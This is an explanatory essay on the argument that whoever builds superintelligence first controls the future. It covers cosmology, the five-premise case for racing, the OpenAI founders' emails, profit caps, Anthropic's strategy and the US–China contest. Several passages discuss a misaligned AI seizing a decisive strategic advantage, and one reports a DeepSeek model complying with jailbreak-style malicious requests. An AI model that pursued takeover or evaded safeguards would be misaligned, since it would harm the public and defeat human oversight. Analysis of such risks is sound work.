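# The argument that whoever builds superintelligence first will control the long-term future, and its use as a reason to race

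## What the claim says and the terms it depends on

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some AI founders, government officials and strategists argue that whoever builds it first could gain lasting control over everyone else, and perhaps over everything humanity might one day reach in space. This is the winner-takes-all premise. Many of them conclude that the right people should therefore build it first. People who argue over the premise often misunderstand one another because they use the same words for claims that differ greatly in scope.

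One of the boldest statements of the claim comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The company aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Altman told an interviewer that if OpenAI succeeded, "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". He added that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

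Accounts differ on when Altman said it. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which former OpenAI employees, law professors and others opposed the company's plan to restructure, dates the remark to 2020. But the letter's endnote cites a video dated 18 May 2019, in which Altman makes the remark about 45 minutes into an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos for the newsletter StrictlyVC, so 2019 is the date to use. The error may come from a second interview, in early 2023, in which Loizos mentions having sat with Altman "three years ago", according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. The blogger thezvi quotes the remark without a date in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

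Two months before the video, OpenAI had announced a new structure that capped what its investors could earn, and Altman's remark reads as a defence of that decision. He was describing a problem that would come with success, not calling for a race.

### How much is in the lightcone

The term "lightcone" comes from relativity. An event's future light cone is every place and time that something could reach from the event at the speed of light or slower. An event, such as a radio signal leaving Earth today, can never affect anything outside its future light cone. In this debate, "the lightcone" usually means the part of the universe that something sent from Earth could ever reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls this part the affectable universe and calculates its size in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

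It has an edge because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. A beam of light that leaves today travels for ever, but the galaxies ahead of it recede, and beyond a certain distance the beam never catches them. Cosmologists find that distance by using comoving coordinates, which factor out the expansion so that each galaxy keeps roughly the same position for all time. Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t relative to today. Light then covers c/a(t) of comoving distance per unit of time, and the farthest it can ever get is

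$$R_{max} = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{c}{a(t)}\,dt$$

where t₀ is the present. The integral is finite because a(t) ends up growing exponentially, with lengths doubling about every 12 billion years. If space were already growing at exactly that steady rate, the answer would be 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. The proportional rate of expansion is in fact a little higher today than it will be later, which trims the result. Ord gets 16.5 billion light years, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion.

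The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and, on Ord's figures, between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Those galaxies are less than 5% of the ones astronomers can currently observe. Most of the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, is already out of reach, though writers often mistake it for the region that humanity could settle. Ord puts the total starlight in the affectable universe at about 4×10⁴⁶ watts. Humanity currently controls about 1.2×10¹³ watts.

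These figures are upper limits because they assume travel at the speed of light. A spacecraft that averages a tenth of light speed gets a tenth as far, and because volume scales with the cube of distance, it can reach only a thousandth as much matter. That would still be about 20 million galaxies. The calculation also assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord says some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that without the acceleration the analysis would need redoing.

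The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity could eventually reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, enough for around 10³⁵ biological human lives or around 10⁵⁸ digital minds. Both population estimates rest on assumptions about future technology that nobody can check, and the digital one also assumes that human minds can run on computers.

The reachable region is also shrinking. Its radius falls by about one light year each year, which removes 3/(16.5 billion) of the volume, or roughly one part in 5 billion, and about three galaxies. Bostrom used losses like this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Ord thinks they give little reason to rush, since a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years about 2%. Waiting a year would be worth it if it improved the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. Any urgency in the argument for racing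 therefore has to come from the thought that somebody else will get there first.

### What winning would mean

Altman spoke of AGI, while the argument for racing usually concerns superintelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a system could meet that standard without being far more capable than the best human minds. The usual account of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the work of improving AI. If that happens, a developer who starts a few months ahead might end up far ahead in ability.

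The standard term for a large enough lead is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, quotes his 2014 definition, under which an actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A country could therefore have such an advantage and never use it. The definition also doesn't specify where the advantage comes from. Military superiority is the obvious route, but Forethought examines a country that outgrows everyone else economically, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm.

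A winner might then set up a "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrows the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applies it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. A democratic world government with both powers would qualify, as would a dictator or an AI that answers to no one.

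Lock-in is distinct from a singleton, though writers often conflate them. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions persist for a very long time and are very hard to change. A singleton might revise its laws and aims in every generation and so lock in very little. Lock-in could also happen without a singleton, for example if several rival powers were stuck in a treaty that none of them could leave. The opposite of lock-in is drift. Ord points out that a civilisation spread over many galaxies would face the possibility that its values change so much that something very different replaces its original aims. Ord does not assume that this would be bad, only that civilisations would take it into account and might try to prevent it.

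Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Not for Private Gain* quotes a warning from OpenAI's website that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". If a laboratory builds the first superintelligence, and the system is misaligned and powerful enough to dominate the world, the AI rather than the laboratory has the decisive strategic advantage. The claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will control the future therefore depends on the builders being able to control what they have built.

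### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that the leader in AI will shape the future may mean any of three things.

The mildest version of the claim is that the leader sets the rules for AI: the technical standards, the terms on which others get access, and the norms about acceptable use. Much of the talk about democratic leadership assumes only this. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May of that year, Altman wrote, "We want to make sure democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI." That sentence alone doesn't imply that the winner's control would be permanent or extend to other galaxies. In the same letter, he contrasts an earlier time, when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", with "a world of many great AGI companies". This differs greatly from the 2019 picture, in which one company might capture everything. Altman still worries about concentrated power,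 though. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) covers an August interview in which he warned of a future where a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say.

A stronger claim is that the leader gains lasting dominance on Earth, meaning that its rivals can no longer catch up or resist, either because they would lose a war or because their economies have become too small to matter. In the purest version of Forethought's growth scenario, the leading country eventually produces more than 99% of world output. The leader could then dictate terms on almost anything, not just the rules for AI.

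The third and strongest claim, made in Altman's 2019 remark, is that the leader could control the reachable universe for good. This goes far beyond dominance on Earth. On Ord's figures, the starlight in the affectable universe is about 10²⁹ times the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Even at the speed of light, a civilisation would need about 30 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe, to reach half of the reachable galaxies, and control "for good" would have to last at least that long.

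Someone can believe any of these claims without believing the ones above it. A government might write the rules for AI during a ten-year lead and then lose the lead. A country might dominate the Earth for centuries and never settle another star system. Forethought thinks space resources would let a dominant country lock in its position but would not create that position, unless the contest for those resources is itself winner-takes-all. So a politician's statement that the leader in AI will write the rules is evidence that the politician believes the first claim, but it isn't evidence that they believe the third, even if the two claims often appear together.

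### The argument in five premises

The full argument for racing, the one that appeals to the lightcone, runs as follows.

1. Being first to build superintelligence gives a decisive advantage over everyone else.
2. The holder can make that advantage permanent.
3. Permanent control on Earth extends to space, and in the end to the whole reachable universe.
4. The value of the future depends heavily on who holds that control.
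5. Racing raises the chance of a good winner by more than it raises the chance of disaster.

The conclusion is that the people who would use the future well should race to build superintelligence first.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If the first is false, finishing first brings a lead that others can close. If the second is false, the winner gains a period of supremacy, which may be very valuable, but great powers have won and lost supremacy before. If the third is false, the contest is over one planet rather than 20 billion galaxies. Someone who rejects only the third premise can still argue for racing, but can't use astronomical stakes to outweigh a serious risk of catastrophe.

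The fourth premise is needed because, even if the first three are true, it would make little sense to race against a rival who would do roughly the same things with the future. Its phrase "who holds that control" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It may refer to which humans hold control, such as one company or another, or the United States or China. It may also refer to whether humans or a misaligned AI hold it. Someone who thinks it matters hugely whether humans or a misaligned AI hold control, but matters little which humans do, accepts premise 4 in a sense. But that person has no reason to race against other humans, and has a strong reason to avoid anything that makes misalignment more likely.

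The fifth premise compares two changes in probability, each weighted by how much is at stake. A person can be sure that the wrong winner would be terrible and still reject the premise, if racing mostly makes everybody, including the right people, build superintelligence with less care. The premise also depends on how the rival responds, because speeding up gains little if the rival speeds up by the same amount.

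Altman's well-known 2019 remark gives the first three premises on this list together, qualified by a "maybe". It touches on the fourth, since Altman clearly thought it mattered whether a group of investors ended up with the prize. It doesn't address the fifth, which turns a worry about power into a reason to go faster.

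## The founders' case for building it first

The founders of the leading AI companies mostly argued that AGI was coming whether or not they built it, rather than that it was safe. If nobody can stop other people from building it, a careful group that stays out of the field prevents nothing and leaves the job to someone else. And if the first builder may gain enormous power, it matters a great deal who builds it first. So a careful group should try to be first, even if it would rather that nobody built AGI for another fifty years.

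The argument requires the careful group to be better than whoever would otherwise win, but not especially wise. It also requires the founders to compare themselves fairly with their rivals, and it assumes that their entry won't make everyone else hurry. A lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails public, so there is unusually direct evidence on both of these points.

### A friendly AI, then a single careful project

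The reasoning is older than any of today's AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. In its early years the institute hoped to build a "friendly" AI itself, meaning one whose goals would stay good for humans while it improved its own design. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that could improve itself this way to quickly outstrip everything else, so he thought a friendly one had to come before any unfriendly one. The institute never came close to building it and turned to mathematical research on the problem. MIRI now campaigns for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development.

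DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, had early ties to this circle. At a San Francisco conference in August 2010, its co-founder Demis Hassabis announced his ambition to build AGI. A profile carried by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, says he stalled before saying the term. Around the same time, he went to a party at the home of the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet him, according to a New York Times history in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023).

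Hassabis hoped to manage the risks by gathering the best AI developers into one team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. The attraction is that a project without serious rivals can stop to check its work without being overtaken. But everyone else has to trust whoever runs the project, and after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, they also had to trust Google.

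R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) recounts how Elon Musk tried to keep Google from buying DeepMind. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he said, meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page. Google bought DeepMind anyway, for about $500 million. Page agreed to a safety council that included Musk, but it met only once, and Musk concluded that it was "basically bullshit".

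Hassabis saw that meeting differently. In Mallaby's telling, DeepMind had invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman in good faith, and they used what they heard to set up a competitor. Hassabis later gave up on formal safeguards of this kind. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he says in Mallaby's book, as quoted by the LessWrong user williamkiely. He adds that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis.

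### Someone other than Google

The competitor was OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If so, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world.

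Those three sentences make nearly the whole argument for building AGI first, but they leave out why Google would be worse and what Google might do once it had a rival. Musk addressed the first point when he told a jury in 2026 that OpenAI would not exist if Page hadn't called him a "speciesist", which Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains as someone who cares more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. He also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

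A month later, Altman proposed a fuller plan to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. The technology would serve the good of the world, and where it wasn't clear what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". The five he proposed were himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Ten years later, in a letter that OpenAI published, Altman acknowledged that many people around the company in its early days thought AI belonged only with a few trusted people who could "handle it".

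The 2026 trial produced more such evidence. Field (2026), in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, describes an October 2015 exchange in which Altman suggested a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" before anything dangerous was released. In November, Musk proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

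These documents mix the remedy of being first and then behaving well with the quite different one of making sure that nobody wins. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, described the second to a fact-checker in March 2016, writing that many agents of similar ability could keep a single bad actor in check. That only works if no agent pulls far ahead, so it can't help in the case the founders feared most, where one does.

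In January 2016, Musk forwarded an email from a critic who thought that giving AI away could increase the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, replied with the case of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in an AI's ability. If a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had a lot of hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that everyone should share in the benefits of AI rather than in the science. "Yup," Musk replied. OpenAI would thus keep the technology to itself in a hard takeoff, the scenario where finishing first matters most.

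OpenAI also sped up the race from its first day. On the morning of its launch in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff. The next day, OpenAI raised the salary of each member of its founding team by $100,000. By February, Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wanted OpenAI to work urgently and show a significant result within six to nine months.

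### The quarrel over who would control OpenAI

By the summer of 2017 the founders were planning a for-profit company, and they faced the same question about themselves that they had asked about Hassabis. Field describes a proposed division of the shares that gave Musk 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. Notes by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis record that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread out after the first two or three years. Musk replied that this was "very annoying."

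On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email in full. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal is "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create one. But they objected that the structure under discussion offered Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Although he said he didn't want that, the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. They concluded that it made no sense to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

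In the same email, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his "political goals". Musk replied that day that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that, according to Zilis's notes, Altman admitted he had lost a lot of trust with the other two.

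These people feared that one man or one company would rule the world. That is the middle of the three claims set out earlier, lasting dominance on Earth, and a much smaller claim than Altman's remark about the lightcone two years later. The fear still divided four people who had agreed, less than two years earlier, that they were the responsible alternative.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified at the trial about a staff meeting where Musk explained why he was leaving. Musk was unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to move faster, according to Local News Matters. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that he also feared another company would reach AGI first and misuse it. Achiam told him that a race was unsafe and reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and another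 colleague gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass on it.

Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, but in May 2026 the jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. The emails are more useful here than the trial, because most were written years before anyone was preparing for court.

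### A profit cap for a world with one winner

OpenAI needed far more money than its founders had expected. They had planned to raise $100 million, and the nonprofit eventually received a little over $130 million in donations. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a subsidiary that could take money from investors but limited their returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and the company expected a lower limit for later investors. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

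Suppose someone invested $10 million. If the stake grew twentyfold, the investor would keep all $200 million. If it grew ten-thousandfold, to $100 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $99 billion would go to the nonprofit. Because the cap affected only extraordinary returns, it makes most sense for people who think there is a real chance that one company ends up with a large part of the world's wealth. OpenAI wrote at the time that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees.

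The profit cap governed only how money was divided. Other rules determined who would control the technology. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, excluded AGI from what Microsoft could use.

In May 2025, Altman said OpenAI was dropping its cap on investors' returns because the field had shifted from one dominant AGI effort to "many great AGI companies." This reasoning has some merit. If rivals compete away most of the profit, no investor gets a ten-thousandfold return, and a cap at 100 times the investment would rarely apply. But then investors would have had little reason to want the cap removed, and *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that some recent investments were conditional on its removal. The columnist Parmy Olson's explanation, in a Bloomberg piece republished by Advisor Perspectives, is that with OpenAI valued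 at $300 billion, some of the earliest investors may already have been approaching 100 times their money.

Altman also gave practical reasons. He said that ordinary stock would make it easier to raise capital and buy other companies, and that demand for AI had turned out far higher than expected (Fortune, 2025). These are good reasons to want a simpler structure, but they don't show that the case the cap was meant for had become impossible. A safeguard that matters only in an unlikely case is still worth having if that case is bad enough.

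The new structure took effect in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft holds roughly 27%. The foundation will get extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it still appoints the company's directors. But it has lost its claim to all profits above the cap, which would have been most of the money if one company won the race. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) objects that the tenfold condition gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better. It also notes that the restructuring ended the foundation's special right to govern AGI, and that Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI.

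### The promise to stop competing

If the aim is for a careful group to build superintelligence first, it shouldn't matter which careful group does. OpenAI accepted this in its 2018 Charter, saying that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Brockman expressing the same idea: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

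The promise is generous, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to succeeding, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, but its current status is unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, leaves it out of the five principles that OpenAI says now guide its work, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause in it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also required the new company to adopt the Charter as a condition of the 2025 restructuring, a requirement that a lawyer in the Delaware office called one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain points out that the clause doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in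 the certificate of incorporation.

In its 2026 principles, OpenAI does expect periods when it must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. In September the company disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). This cooperation is useful, but all three companies are still competing, whereas the Charter committed OpenAI to stop.

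### Anthropic's reason for existing

Anthropic began when Amodei and other OpenAI employees left to start their own laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and is not fixed. He concludes that a company that does these things well can lower the risk for the whole industry. His account differs from how the founding looks from outside, as another case of people who distrust the leader creating another leader.

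Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", and he denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". In his account, competitors copy good practice because they would lose something by not copying it. His example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Published safety methods and detailed reports on risk are meant to spread in a similar way.

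Anthropic's rationale, in this form, is a better argument than the one in Altman's 2015 email. It assumes a different world, in which several companies have powerful AI and keep watching one another. It doesn't need the winner-takes-all premise and is somewhat at odds with it, because if the first to build superintelligence took everything, there would soon be no industry left to influence.

Being ahead still matters. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, because a leader pulls the others along more strongly, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. That speedup may be large, since Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the rivalry between the two companies. Amodei also applies a version of the older argument to states, writing that authoritarian governments must not be allowed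 to build AI first.

Amodei's essay also restates the case almost six years later, and he has strong reasons to conclude that the strategy worked. The essay is therefore good evidence of what he believes in 2026, but weaker evidence of what the founders told one another when they left OpenAI.

### The charge of self-interest

Readers may suspect that the founders' case is a flattering story told by people who stood to become very rich or very powerful. Olson makes this charge against OpenAI. She writes that lifting the profit cap gives the company every reason to release systems faster and with less care, and that there is something distasteful about doing so while claiming to be a nonprofit.

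Altman replies in the 2025 letter that making AI available to everyone takes hundreds of billions of dollars now and may eventually take trillions, and that the nonprofit will stay in control of the company that raises the money. Musk told the jury that the path to safety is for the builders of AGI not to need to make financial returns. But he had suggested a standard corporation alongside a nonprofit in November 2015, and OpenAI has published the registration of a for-profit company that he created in September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed future structure. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a good part of its lead, for its mission. Sacrifices are better evidence than statements because they are harder to fake, though outsiders can't easily check how much a company gave up.

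None of this refutes the argument, since AGI may well be coming anyway and the first builder may well gain great power, regardless of who profits from saying so. Self-interest weakens the step where founders decide that they are the better alternative, because they are judging themselves. Hassabis, Musk, Altman and Amodei each judged himself favourably, and several of them judged the others unfavourably.

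In the same email that warned Musk about dictatorship, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They said they hadn't pushed harder on who would control AGI because they had thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?"

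## The case that democracies must get there before China

The founders argued about which company should build AGI first. Since 2024, the best-known versions of their argument have been about countries, with China as the rival. This makes it easier to argue that one side should win. It was hard to say whether Hassabis or Musk would look after the future better, but most people who live in a democracy would not want to leave it to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It also makes the contest more dangerous, because a state that fears losing can use military force.

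### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, Amodei writes that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. Both sides in a conflict can use it, and it will probably improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. His "current guess" at the best way to do this is an "entente strategy", a term from a forthcoming paper by RAND, a research institute with long ties to the American military.

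1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain for AI.
2. It scales up its AI quickly.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them.
4. It uses its lead to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries that agree to support its efforts to promote democracy.
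6. Its worst adversaries, by now isolated, find that they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same bargain than by fighting "a superior foe".

Amodei likens the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

The lead is meant to stop autocracies from overpowering democracies and, much more ambitiously, to prevent human rights abuses inside the autocracies. Amodei hopes that democracies could offer people everywhere information and AI services that no dictator can block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. The Decoder reports that by January 2026 he was advocating the use of AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

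This aim is hard to reconcile with the sixth step. A ruler who expects the coalition's AI to help his own citizens overthrow him has little reason to accept the benefits the coalition offers for cooperating. He might still give in if he were sure of losing a war, but then the coalition would be relying almost entirely on the threat of force, and it would need a far bigger lead than it would need to make cooperation attractive.

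Amodei says that a lead, "even just a temporary one", would serve the coalition. A few sentences later he hopes that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left the United States without a serious rival. So if the plan works, the adversaries stop competing and the coalition remains superior. Amodei gives no date for any of this. He says it will be very difficult and will need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick.

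He gave a further reason for wanting a lead in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. If the United States isn't ahead, he said, there is a "racing dynamic", but Americans also have to protect themselves from the AI systems they build. He offered a lead as his answer, but called it a guess that "may be futile". The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and bad for American security.

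### Aschenbrenner's stronger version

Four months before Amodei's essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a series called *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China, *The free world must prevail*, claims that whoever has superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", a military argument to which Amodei gives little emphasis.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had a lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years in military technology, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, in which case a lead of one to three years could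 matter as much as the coalition's lead did. If an intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of a few months could be enough.

The example shows what a technological lead does to an army that can't retaliate, but China has hundreds of nuclear weapons and Iraq had none. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every missile fired. This is a forecast about weapons nobody has built, and he says only that it "seems likely".

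He then argues that a dictator's victory could be permanent. Past dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn on them. A robot army could obey one leader perfectly, and AI systems with near-perfect lie detection could check every citizen for disloyalty. Coups and uprisings would become impossible, so superintelligence could let dictators "lock in their power". Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and a free society can notice and correct its mistakes. This gives anyone unsure about ethics a good reason to fear a permanent dictatorship more than a temporary one, but also a reason to fear permanent rule by anybody else.

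Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. Developers may need to slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion, say by six months, to make sure they can trust the systems they are building. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so he expects it not to slow down. The argument works if the leader knows roughly how far ahead it is and is willing to give up part of its lead. But Aschenbrenner also says that a few months might decide everything, and the more a leader believes that, the less willing it will be to slow down.

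He finds the idea that a treaty could remove the need for a lead "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by secretly breaking it. He wants the United States to offer China a deal only once it is clear that America will win. China would get a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return it would accept a non-proliferation regime and common safety rules.

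That deal does not solve the problem of the permanent dictator. If nobody interferes in China's affairs, the CCP is free to build the obedient police force that Aschenbrenner fears, unless the shared benefits exclude the means to build one. His deal protects other countries from the Party, while Amodei's plan aims to change how authoritarian countries are governed.

Aschenbrenner says that the same path worked for nuclear weapons and is the only one known to work. The history fits his plan less well than he suggests. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came out of negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union when both had large arsenals. The treaty is a precedent for two armed rivals restraining other countries rather than for a clear winner setting terms.

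### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, is the most recent full statement of the case. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has adopted AI faster in its economy and security services and sold it cheaply around the world. Anthropic thinks decisions made in 2026 will determine which happens.

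Anthropic's argument about repression is close to Aschenbrenner's. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited what they could do, and powerful AI may remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese state has combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control an ethnic minority. But the authorities also recruited very large numbers of police, so Xinjiang is better evidence that technology extends what human enforcers can do than that it can replace them.

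But AI can be good enough to automate a regime's police without being the world's best. In the company's favourable scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. If those models are enough to free a dictator from needing human enforcers, the American lead only delays that outcome by a year or two. The lead would do more for people outside China, by making it harder for Beijing to coerce them or sell the same tools to other autocrats.

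The military argument depends more directly on who is first. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks, to selected partners only. The paper argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model before an American one, the CCP could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. It adds that a government can deploy a new AI capability in weeks. Even a short lead matters here because defenders can use the time to repair their software. With access to Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

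Anthropic also argues that a close race between American and Chinese developers would be less safe, because companies would feel pressure to release models without enough testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The company cites evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. In a test by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures concern misuse by customers, and are weak evidence of which country's developers could keep a superintelligence under control.

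To secure the lead, Anthropic asks the American government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants action against distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities) and support for exports of American AI. Several of these measures would hurt Anthropic's competitors, and The Decoder notes that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition.

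### Can a lead be locked in if there is no finish line?

Anthropic writes that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". It also objects to the word "race" because it suggests "a finish line, after which one side will conclusively secure victory", whereas Anthropic expects the contest for advantage to continue.

The two statements can be compatible. Suppose that Chinese developers match each American model 18 months after its release, by which time the Americans have a better one. The United States would keep its lead, but the contest would never end, and it would have to keep defending that lead with export controls and new research. "Lock in" would then mean only "secure", which fits the paper's stated goal of a "safe, near-term lead".

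Other passages don't fit this reading. Anthropic says that more computing power lets laboratories run more experiments to find better algorithms, and that this loop will tighten as AI does more of the research. The result would be "a durable lead in AI itself", and in the favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. If the loop is strong enough, followers will at some point be unable to catch up, and that point is a finish line even if nobody notices it at the time.

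Even a lead that stays the same length in time could become close to decisive if progress speeds up. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a developer 24 months ahead is four times as capable as its rival. If that measure doubles every three months, the same lead makes the developer 256 times as capable.

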